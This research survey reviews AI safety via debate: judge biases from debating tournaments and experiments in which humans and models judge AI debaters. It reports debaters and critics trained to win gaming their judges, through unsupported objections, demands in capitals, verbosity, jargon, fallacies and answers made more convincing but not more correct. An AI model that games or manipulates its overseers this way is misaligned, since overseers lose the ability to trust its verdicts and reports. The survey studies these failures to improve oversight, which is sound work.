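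No published experiment appears to have tested whether debaters in AI oversight predict increasingly extreme consequences as a debate goes on, or whether judges make more mistakes when debaters do this. Researchers have mostly used questions with known answers, about stories, physics or mathematics, which make it easy to score the judge but give debaters few opportunities to predict a disaster. Even if debaters did not escalate in those experiments, the same debaters might still escalate when arguing over a policy.

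### Questions that invite escalation

Forecasts, policy choices and research plans are more vulnerable to escalating arguments than mathematics is, because nobody can check their future consequences during the debate. Suppose a proposer recommends sharing a dataset with another laboratory. A critic could argue that someone might steal it, use it to train a dangerous model and eventually cause a catastrophe. A critic rewarded for every rejection could make a similar argument against almost any plan, but the judge can't forbid such arguments because a few plans really are dangerous.

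Narrowing the debate to one step, as in the OpenAI physics debates, also works less well here. A single false step defeats a mathematical proof, but Bob's chain may have no false step, because a trade deal might fail and a recession might follow. If Alice can challenge only one step, Bob can defend it as a real possibility and win the round, even though the whole chain is very unlikely. The judge would have to rule on the probability of all five steps together and compare it with the chance that rejecting the plan would also lead to war.

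## What tournament judging shows about judges of argument

Judges at debating tournaments regularly rule on policies and predictions without being able to check what the debaters tell them. They have developed rules for this over several decades, and researchers have searched tournament results for signs of bias.

The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior judges first compiled for the 2015 championship in Malaysia, covers British Parliamentary debate. Four teams of two compete, with two teams on each side of a motion such as "This House would allow prisoners to vote". They learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before the debate. Each debater speaks for seven minutes, and a panel of judges then ranks the teams from first to fourth.

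### The ordinary intelligent voter

The judges must each take the view of an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news closely but has no opinion on the motion and no specialist knowledge of it. They rank the teams by how persuasive this person would find them. The imagined voter sees through fallacies, so judges can't excuse a bad argument on the grounds that a real voter would have fallen for it. An economist on the panel has to set aside what only economists know, and a debater who mentions the Laffer curve without explaining it should get no credit.

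Judges also have to stay out of the argument. They can't finish a good point that a team nearly made, or refute a bad one. An unanswered argument keeps whatever force it had when the speaker made it. Judges may give a wildly implausible claim very little weight, but they can't disregard it just because they see the flaw.

The last speaker may not introduce new arguments, since nobody could reply. Judges ignore any that appear but don't penalise the team further. The speaker may still offer new rebuttals, new examples and new explanations of old arguments, so judges have to decide what counts as a new argument. A claim counts as one if it opens up an issue that the other side has little or no chance to answer. When the last speaker explains an old argument in a new way, judges have to estimate how well it would have survived a reply, which the manual treats as a last resort.

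Suppose these rules applied to the mill debate. Bob says the newspaper notice covered the whole mill, and Alice runs out of turns before she can answer. A tournament judge would have to give Bob credit for the claim, even if the judge had studied the mill's history and knew he was wrong. That is fair to the contestants, who can't know what a particular judge has studied. In AI oversight, the aim is a correct verdict, so the judge should use that knowledge.

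### Rules against shifting, exaggeration and abuse

The rules are strictest about goalpost shifts. The first speaker defines the motion, and except in very rare cases only the first opposing speaker may challenge the definition. A team can impose a burden on its opponents only if the burden follows from the motion or from an argument the opponents have made. In one of the manual's examples, the debate is about whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, and the opposition argues that it is illegal. If the other side agrees but argues that some illegal acts are legitimate, the opposition gains nothing by proving illegality again and has to show why illegality matters.

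Under this rule, Bob's demand for a dated photograph of working looms would earn no credit unless he could explain why the question required one. Teams also can't get credit for two arguments that contradict each other. But the opposition doesn't have to propose an alternative to the policy it attacks, so it has the same advantage as a critic that offers no answer of its own.

The manual deals with exaggeration in two examples about votes for prisoners. In the first, the opposition complains that the proposed policy doesn't exclude children, so imprisoned children could vote. Judges must reject this because nobody could reasonably read the policy that way. In the second, the opposition complains that murderers could vote. This is a fair argument, since it isn't obvious that the policy excludes them or that it should. Asking what a reasonable person would take a claim to mean is a good defence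 against straw men, but it is less useful against a long chain of unlikely consequences, because the chain doesn't depend on misreading the claim.

The position on personal attacks is less clear. *Words Matter?*, a dissertation on university debating by Huyền Nguyễn (2021; not the co-author of the study of models' confidence), reports that tournaments ban them in speeches and gives this as a reason to study tournaments instead of political debates. But under the World Universities Debating Championships manual, a separate "equity" team deals with offensive conduct. Judges consider it only if it makes the speaker less persuasive or is unfair to others. No offence automatically loses a team the debate, because another team could always commit the same offence and argue worse.

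This arrangement is much milder than requiring a judge to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Like Krabbe's penalties, it would leave the judge free to accept a liar's answer if it was right. But equity teams deal with conduct such as racism, and tournaments offer no evidence on whether the same approach would work for false statements.

### Judges from the same region

Two of the four teams advance from each elimination round at the world championships, so a team's average chance of advancing is 50%. In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien examined whether having a judge from its own region (Europe, North America or Australasia) helped a team in the early elimination rounds in Berlin and Manila.

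In Berlin, 21% of teams advanced when the panel had no independent judge (one the tournament had selected for experience) from their region. With one such judge, 52% advanced, and with two or more, 60% did. The difference was greatest when one team had two independent judges from its region and an opponent had none. In those match-ups, the team with two advanced 72% of the time and the team with none 16%. But in the 26 match-ups where one team had two and an opponent had one, each advanced exactly half the time.

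Falkenstien takes this last result as evidence against deliberate cheating, since two partisan judges could outvote one. Falkenstien thinks it more likely that judges find familiar styles and arguments slightly more convincing, and that this matters when nobody on the panel speaks up for the other team. Adding an inexperienced judge from the neglected region raised that team's chances only from 20% to 31%, while adding an experienced one raised them to 50%.

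The pattern is striking, but its size is uncertain. The samples were small, and the results within a room aren't independent because one team's success takes a place from another. The tournaments also didn't assign judges to rooms at random. Some teams had no judge from their region while an opponent had at least two. More than half of these teams were North American, so differences in ability could explain part of the gap. Falkenstien replies that low-ranked teams also did better with a judge from their region, advancing 40% of the time instead of 25%, but that difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.55).

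Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, tried to control for ability when studying the Tournament of Champions, an American high-school competition, from 2004 to 2009. Their model used the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. They found evidence that judges favoured debaters from some regions and one side of the debate, but no evidence of bias by sex. They also found many cases in which C beat A, and suggested that bias might explain them.

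Such cycles are a rough measure of consistency that doesn't require knowing who deserved to win. If every debate were a coin toss, 25% of groups of three teams would produce a cycle. If the stronger team won 80% of the time, the figure would be 16%, and at 95% it would be about 5%. Not every cycle is the judges' fault, since teams have bad days and one team's style may suit it against another.

Official results from the world championships can't show how often judges agree when they decide alone. Panel members compare provisional rankings, try to reach a consensus within about 15 minutes, and vote on whatever they still dispute. The ballot records only the panel's final ranking.

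### Fluency and experience

Nguyễn analysed 1,517 transcribed speeches from major tournaments, 984 of which had individual scores. Women's speeches scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than men's on average. Non-native English speakers scored 0.92 standard deviations lower than native speakers, and 0.46 lower after adjusting for other characteristics of the speakers and debates. Judges are supposed to ignore an accent as long as they can understand it. Some of the language gap may be legitimate, because a fluent speaker can explain more in seven minutes.

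Nguyễn attributes the gap between men's and women's scores mainly to features of the speeches, such as women's greater use of hedges and fillers like "um". Except for fillers, Nguyễn found no robust evidence that judges punished women more heavily than men for the same feature. The scoring could still be unfair, because an "um" has no bearing on whether an argument is sound and, as Nguyễn acknowledges, the standards may have evolved to reward whatever men tend to do better. If judges prefer speeches without hedges, an AI debater could raise its score by sounding more certain, without offering better evidence.

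In a larger set of 39,168 scores from 4,896 panels, experience did not make judges even-handed. Accomplished male chairs gave higher scores than other chairs, but were less generous to women than to men. Panels with a female chair gave lower scores to both women and men. Having a judge of the same sex doesn't seem to help debaters in the way that having a judge from the same region might. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* also reports no evidence that female debaters did better in front of female judges.

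### Political bias

Gantt's *The "dirty slate"* (2005) looked for political bias in parliamentary debate using tournament results and surveys of how people perceived the judging. Both pointed towards bias. McKaiser, in an essay based on personal experience, describes a possible mechanism in which judges expect stronger proof of arguments that aren't liberal, and even conservative debaters accept this. If so, the judge is changing the standard of proof depending on the argument, and a rule that restrains only the debaters won't help.

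Tournaments attract people with similar politics. In the study of debaters' beliefs described next, only 26% placed themselves at 5 or above on a scale from 0 (very left) to 10 (very right). A judge drawn from such a group may not notice that one side had to prove more than the other.

### Debaters who convince themselves

Arguing for a position also makes people more inclined to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021, *Self-Persuasion*) surveyed 473 debaters across 19 motions at four international tournaments. Debaters argued randomly assigned sides, so any systematic difference in belief between the sides had to come from the assignment.

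The debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points.

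| Gap | After 15 minutes' preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual beliefs, by assigned side** | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| **Confidence in the proposing side, by assigned side** | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| **Factual beliefs, by political agreement with the motion** | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The debate didn't significantly change either gap between the assigned sides. (The later confidence figure comes only from the two online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate.) Debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards, so they had been listening. The hour of argument seems to have reduced the political gap, perhaps because many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

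Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. A gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs remained the next day. Tournament judges, who had no side to defend, answered the factual questions slightly more accurately than the debaters. They also predicted the bias well. For the online tournaments, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8.

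A debater who accuses an opponent of twisting the evidence may therefore be sincere but wrong. Sincerity could still be some evidence of truth, since the experiment didn't record accusations and the shift was only a few percentage points. But even a judge who could detect insincerity perfectly would miss false accusations that the accuser believed, and penalties for deliberate lying wouldn't deter them. Requiring the accuser to cite a passage would help whatever the accuser believes.

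Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, so believing one's own case may give a small competitive advantage, although the result was only marginally significant. The AI debaters that Prasad and Nguyen tested also became more confident, but they were betting on their own debates and may have overrated their skill. The human debaters were predicting the results of debates in other rooms, so overrating their own skill can't explain their confidence.

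### Playing to the judge

Many competitors in American policy debate speak at around 300 words a minute, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former high-school debater. The timetable encourages this. In the high-school version, the team defending the plan has five minutes to answer two opposing speeches totaling 13 minutes. If judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded, a team gains by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. The opponents then have to speed up too, and neither team can safely slow down alone. A specialist judge may still be able to follow the exchange, but a newcomer would probably learn very little.

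In the comments on the post, David Africa, who reports having won the world's biggest debating tournament and chaired the judging of its next final, describes similar habits in parliamentary debate. He says debaters talk quickly and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward this, and that he has seen something similar in a few experiments with AI debaters. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that instructing judges isn't enough, since the world championship manual already warns them not to reward a speaker for sounding intelligent.

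Ethan Elasky, a former debater whose 2026 experiments let the critic agree with the proposer, goes further in the same discussion. Elasky says the American formats in which competitors have tried hardest to win have "degenerated" into games with almost no fixed rules except two sides, speaking times and an announced topic, which the debaters often don't argue about. Elasky and Africa both think human debate is more useful for finding out how AI debate might fail than for showing that it will work.

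The post itself is more optimistic. It recommends policy debate's ban on new arguments in the last four speeches, which would stop a critic from saving its best objection until nobody can answer. Elasky points out that human formats are difficult to copy because human debaters have to set out their whole case at the start, while the theory of AI debate deals with arguments far too large to write out, so the debaters explore only one branch. Requiring a complete case would limit the method to problems in MA, roughly the class NP with some randomness allowed, instead of PSPACE as in the 2018 analogy.

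### Contests without a right answer

Tournament organisers try to choose motions with good arguments on both sides, and after the first round they match teams with similar records. A draw decides which side each team defends. These practices make the contest fair, but they leave no correct answer to check a verdict against. Researchers can show that something irrelevant affected a result, or that several results are inconsistent with one another, but not how often judges reach the truth. A perfectly consistent panel could still reward false claims every time, and a panel with a regional bias might be right whenever the evidence was clear.

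At the championships Nguyễn studied, ratings from fellow judges and from debaters helped determine which judges advanced to later rounds. This gave judges a good reason to listen carefully and explain their decisions well, but it may also have encouraged them to share their raters' tastes. Someone hired to judge AI debates would have different incentives and probably much less training, so we can't use tournament results to estimate how large that person's biases would be.

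Close contests also make small biases look powerful. Suppose a judge gives each debater points for their arguments, then adds 3 points for a confident style. If the stronger debater's lead on the arguments is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, the bonus reverses 60% of the verdicts in which only the weaker debater has that style. If the stronger debater has a document that gives them a 20-point lead, the same bonus reverses none. We should expect the biases seen in tournaments to matter most in AI debates about forecasts and policies, where neither side can produce decisive evidence, and much less where the judge can look up the answer in a document.

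## How well people and models judge AI debates

Unlike tournament debates, experiments on debate as a form of oversight use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right. In most of these experiments, the debaters are hired people or prompted language models who aren't trained on the judge's verdicts. The experiments are therefore a good test of judges, but they reveal much less about debaters, who have had little chance to learn what wins.

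### Debates about hidden texts

The earliest studies found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. These were two 2022 papers by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues cite.

A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Software highlighted the debaters' genuine quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

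When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate was no longer better than consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. About a third of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. Repetition gave GPT-4 no advantage, so it was probably due to a lack of skill.

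In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy with AI debaters too. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from later that year, Michael says that judges in Khan's experiments became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but the AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

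Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tried debate on many tasks with no hidden text. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate on these tasks was little better than asking the judge the question directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

Debate has an advantage when the text is hidden from the judge, who starts out knowing nothing about it and learns something from every quotation. Like the liar in the 2018 pixel game, a dishonest debater can choose which passages to show but can't forge one. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests to Elasky and colleagues that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. The judge in the mill debate hasn't read the archive, so that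 debate also has a hidden text. But someone assessing a computer program can usually read all of it and still can't tell whether it works.

### Changing people's minds about technology

Carro and colleagues tested people on 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed would probably choose the false one. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words each.

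Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. Among judges who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study had 507 human judgments across five conditions, with only about 90 people in the main debate condition.

The debate group's gain may look larger than it is because the group started so low. If the debate had only made judges guess at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. With so few judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly above 50%, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be chance. Adding the people who read the same kind of debate before a group discussion gives better evidence. In this combined group, 61.3% were right, which would be very unlikely if they were guessing. Debate probably did help, though by less than the measured 16 points.

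Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy in this experiment. About a quarter of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, and 75% of them were right. A protocol could therefore act only on confident verdicts and handle the other questions another way.

The researchers also told each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted a broader position, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. They expected that a model trained to be truthful, when told to defend a false statement, might otherwise exploit ambiguous wording until both debaters were saying nearly the same thing. In the mill debate, for example, Bob might explain that 1971 was when the mill "began to close". The instruction probably made the debates clearer, but the results don't show how judges would cope if debaters were free to shift their claims.

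### Persuasive style in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and was told not to invent evidence. The 369 participants, who had not read the stories, each judged one debate.

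The researchers generated a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known bias in human judgment. They did this in four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented first.
- **Verbosity:** it uses more words than it needs and adds another supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** it uses legal or forensic-sounding terms that add nothing.
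- **Fallacies:** it relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.

Making two versions of each manipulation for each side produced 64 manipulated debates, for a total of 68.

| Side using the manipulation | Judges | Share choosing the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 72 | 70.8% |
| **First speaker** | 148 | 66.9% |
| **Second speaker** | 149 | 49.7% |

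The first speaker did 17.2 points better when using the manipulation than when facing it. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using the manipulation, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant. Oddly, first speakers did no better with a manipulation than in the plain debates, so the whole shift came from second speakers. This may be due to chance, since only 72 judges assessed plain debates.

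The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of jargon or padding that hasn't been selected this way. The selection matters less if the result is taken as a warning about training, because training also selects whatever works on the judge.

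A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent never replied to the straw man or the jargon. The case for debate depends on such replies. The experiment measures how people react to manipulation that nobody points out, which is less than the paper's title claims.

The unmanipulated debates were also nearly useless to the judges, about 51% of whom picked the real culprit. The researchers had deliberately paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. These contests were very close, which is when style influences judges most, as in tournament judging.

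Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a first-speaker advantage. But each story used only one speaking order, so they were comparing two stories with two others. Accuracy across the four stories ranged from 29% to 72%, and differences in how hard the stories were could explain much of the gap.

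### Judges who looked for contradictions

Most people in the detective experiment could not tell when a debater was manipulating them. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. They answered the bias question after giving their verdict, so some of them may have called a side biased only because they had rejected it. Fewer than half of the most confident judges were right, unlike in the technology debates.

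A few judges seemed to do much better. Liu and colleagues analysed the explanations of 242 judges. Nine relied on a contradiction in a story or in someone's testimony, and all nine were right. Eight of the nine had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those eight voted for the manipulated side, compared with 63% of the other judges.

The nine judges' results are limited evidence that judges should look for contradictions. All nine had the easiest story, which 72% of judges got right, and nine judges picked at random from those who judged that story would all be right about 5% of the time. Looking for contradictions would suit debates that have turned into mutual accusation, because a judge can find a contradiction without knowing which debater is honest.

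The evidence for relying on physical clues is slightly better. Judges who did so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In a story about a stolen necklace, the figures were 85% and 25%. Many judges who got that story wrong had noticed a colonel's large pockets but overlooked heel marks. But this habit also depended on the story, since judges rarely cited physical clues in the two hardest ones. Relying on physical clues didn't protect them against manipulation either, since 69% of the judges who did so sided with the manipulated debater.

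### Persuasion without an opponent

AI models are now better than expert debaters at changing people's opinions in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for positions on British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased real donations to a charity more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did.

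Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who by then had received eight hours of coaching. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also almost unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

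These conversations resemble consultancy, because nobody argued the other side. They also concerned opinions, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people ended up closer to the truth. In a debate, both sides could use the same skill, and each could expose the other's errors. Still, the 0.05 correlation is bad news for a judge facing mirrored accusations, who will need some way to check the claims if they can't sense which debater is making things up.

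A large number of claims could also defeat an honest opponent, who can't answer 37 of them one by one. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn, which may have helped their judges. Most of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had worn off months later, but that would help little in training, where the reward depends on what the judge thinks at the end of the debate.

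### Panels of judges

Some theorists have proposed using juries against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds. Under majority voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

The researchers got these results by regrouping judgments they already had, and most of the improvement comes from the debates rather than the voting. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 66% of the time. At this level of accuracy, voting adds around five points, and less if the judges share misconceptions.

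Discussing the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people discussed what they had read for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When one person discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

Panels made up of copies of one model were worse at discussion. The researchers used prompts to give some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three, judges outnumbered after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree raised that rate for outnumbered judges to 54%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

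Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and in mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the judges in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

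The cautious choice is to collect separate votes before any discussion, preferably from different models. Copies of one model are likely to be misled by the same argument, and a majority vote would then give the wrong verdict.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Single-model judges also gave mixed results in the technology debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models hardly changed because they already knew many of the answers.

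Elasky and colleagues chose harder tasks (programming problems and visual logic puzzles) whose answers they could check automatically. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally. The table shows how much that score, out of 100, changed when debate replaced consultancy, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves, and how often the critic opposed a correct answer.

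| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate | Correct answers the critic opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash** | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 1% |
| **Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5** | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| **gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 4% |
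| **Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 16% |

The first three gains were significant and the last two changes were not. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken.

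In one of the gpt-oss debates, the judge accepted a wrong answer without checking it, even though the debate contained the information it needed. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed out that case. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, but it had no such rule, and the judge accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

The conditions also help explain the human results. Debaters who had read a hidden story knew more than the judge, and the highlighted quotations made their claims easy to check. In the detective debates, judges couldn't look anything up, and both sides could give a plausible explanation of the same facts. As debaters grow stronger than their judges, they should be more likely to know things the judge doesn't, but their claims may become harder to check.

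The evidence that good judges really check is weaker than the table suggests. Another model, Claude Opus, rated the judges' behaviour, and no person verified its ratings. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that judges did far worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall (the share of a class of answers that a judge correctly identifies) fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which would lower recall anyway, but the researchers suspect that judges were often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

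The update adds mathematics problems and finds gains from debate over consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who saw the answer without any arguments scored 0.750. So in this pairing the critic only undid the harm caused by the proposer's advocacy.

In the comments on the update, Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that the gains remained significant in all five pairings when they used Youden's index, which is zero for any judge who guesses. Plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in those pairings. Michael also thought that a critic who may agree with the proposer is more like part of a grading system than an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol is not adversarial.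 This limits what we can infer from the low rates of false objection in the table. A critic that could win by agreeing had no reason to invent a flaw, so its false objections were probably mistakes.

### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues also tried stopping the debate after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and its score did not change measurably. For the smallest judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but did not improve its verdicts overall.

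Some of the rebuttals were uninformative. In one puzzle debate, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the objection. In a programming debate, a critic skipped a step when tracing the proposer's code. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge who hadn't checked the row or run the code would have seen two debaters contradicting each other, much as in a mirrored accusation, although neither critic had a reason to deceive.

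Replies seem more useful when the judge can't see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, and in 21% the debater with the right answer had failed to respond to the other side. In those debates, a reply could introduce a new passage from the story. When the judge already has the whole program, it can use one good objection to know where to look, and further argument adds little.

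Cutting rebuttals would make the three patterns of decay much harder to sustain, since a proposer that can't reply can't return an accusation, redefine its claim or answer one absurd consequence with another. We can't tell from these experiments how many such exchanges this would prevent, because nobody counted them and the rules discouraged them. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its position but not change it once the debate had started. Liu and colleagues included straw men among their fallacies but didn't measure their effect separately, and debaters arguing about who stole a necklace have few opportunities to predict a catastrophe. In only about two of 154 debates did the New York University team find a wrong verdict after the debater with the right answer had said something false and been exposed.

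Without rebuttals, false objections go unanswered. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers and 70 are right. A critic that wrongly opposes 5% of correct answers would raise three or four false objections, and one that wrongly opposes 16% would raise about eleven. A critic rewarded for every rejection would probably raise many more.

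## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Unlike the critic that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critics that two groups trained in 2026 were rewarded for every rejection, even when the rejected answer was correct. Both critics learned to make objections they couldn't support. In a fairly small experiment, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. A larger experiment at Google DeepMind limited the length of the critic's statements, and the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable. The proposer's answers improved in both experiments.

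### How a verdict changes the model

Training compares different versions of the same turn in a debate. In the method that Kenton and colleagues used at DeepMind, the software picks one turn at random, such as the critique, and keeps everything before it fixed. The model writes several critiques of the same solution, and each version of the debate continues to its end, where the judge votes. Training then makes the critiques that lost the proposer the most votes more likely and the others less likely. Other debates are used to train the proposer's turns in the same way.

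This procedure rewards any critique that wins, whether it won because it was right or because it was in capital letters. It can also make a rare tactic common. Suppose that in one critique out of 1,000, the untrained model demands in capitals that the judge reject the answer. Someone who ran 200 debates with that model would probably never see the tactic. If it works and each training step makes it 10% more common, it will appear in more than one critique in ten after 50 steps.

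Tricks have another advantage over real skill because the same trick can work on every question. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on only a fifth of their problems. A model rewarded for correct answers earned noticeably less reward on new problems than one trained on the full set. The drop was much smaller for a model rewarded for convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI judge has similar weaknesses whatever the question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some problems.

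Training without an opponent can make a model's answers much more convincing without making them more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and suppressing its reasoning. The judge went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled other models, and a strict panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of them.

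### An early success with hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters could help a judge. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debater had an assigned answer, and its reward was the judge's confidence in that answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training.

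The debaters learned to provide more evidence, quoting almost twice as many words in their speeches as before. A model trained as a consultant also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. These debates were too short for a long exchange of accusations, and because the debaters were assigned sides, the experiment could measure only the judges' verdicts. Testing whether training improves a model's answers would require letting the model choose them.

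### A critic that condemned correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with one that let the proposer choose its answer. That experiment used the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both debaters. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the Qwen model in a second.

The experimenters tried two turn orders. In the shorter one, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, and the judge ruled. In the longer one, the proposer replied to the critic, who then made a final statement. For comparison, the experimenters also trained one proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and another on the correct answers, which they expected to do best.

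With the Llama judge, the proposer's answers became more accurate in every run, and both forms of debate finished between the two comparison runs. With the Qwen judge, the four methods differed little. That judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic had little to add.

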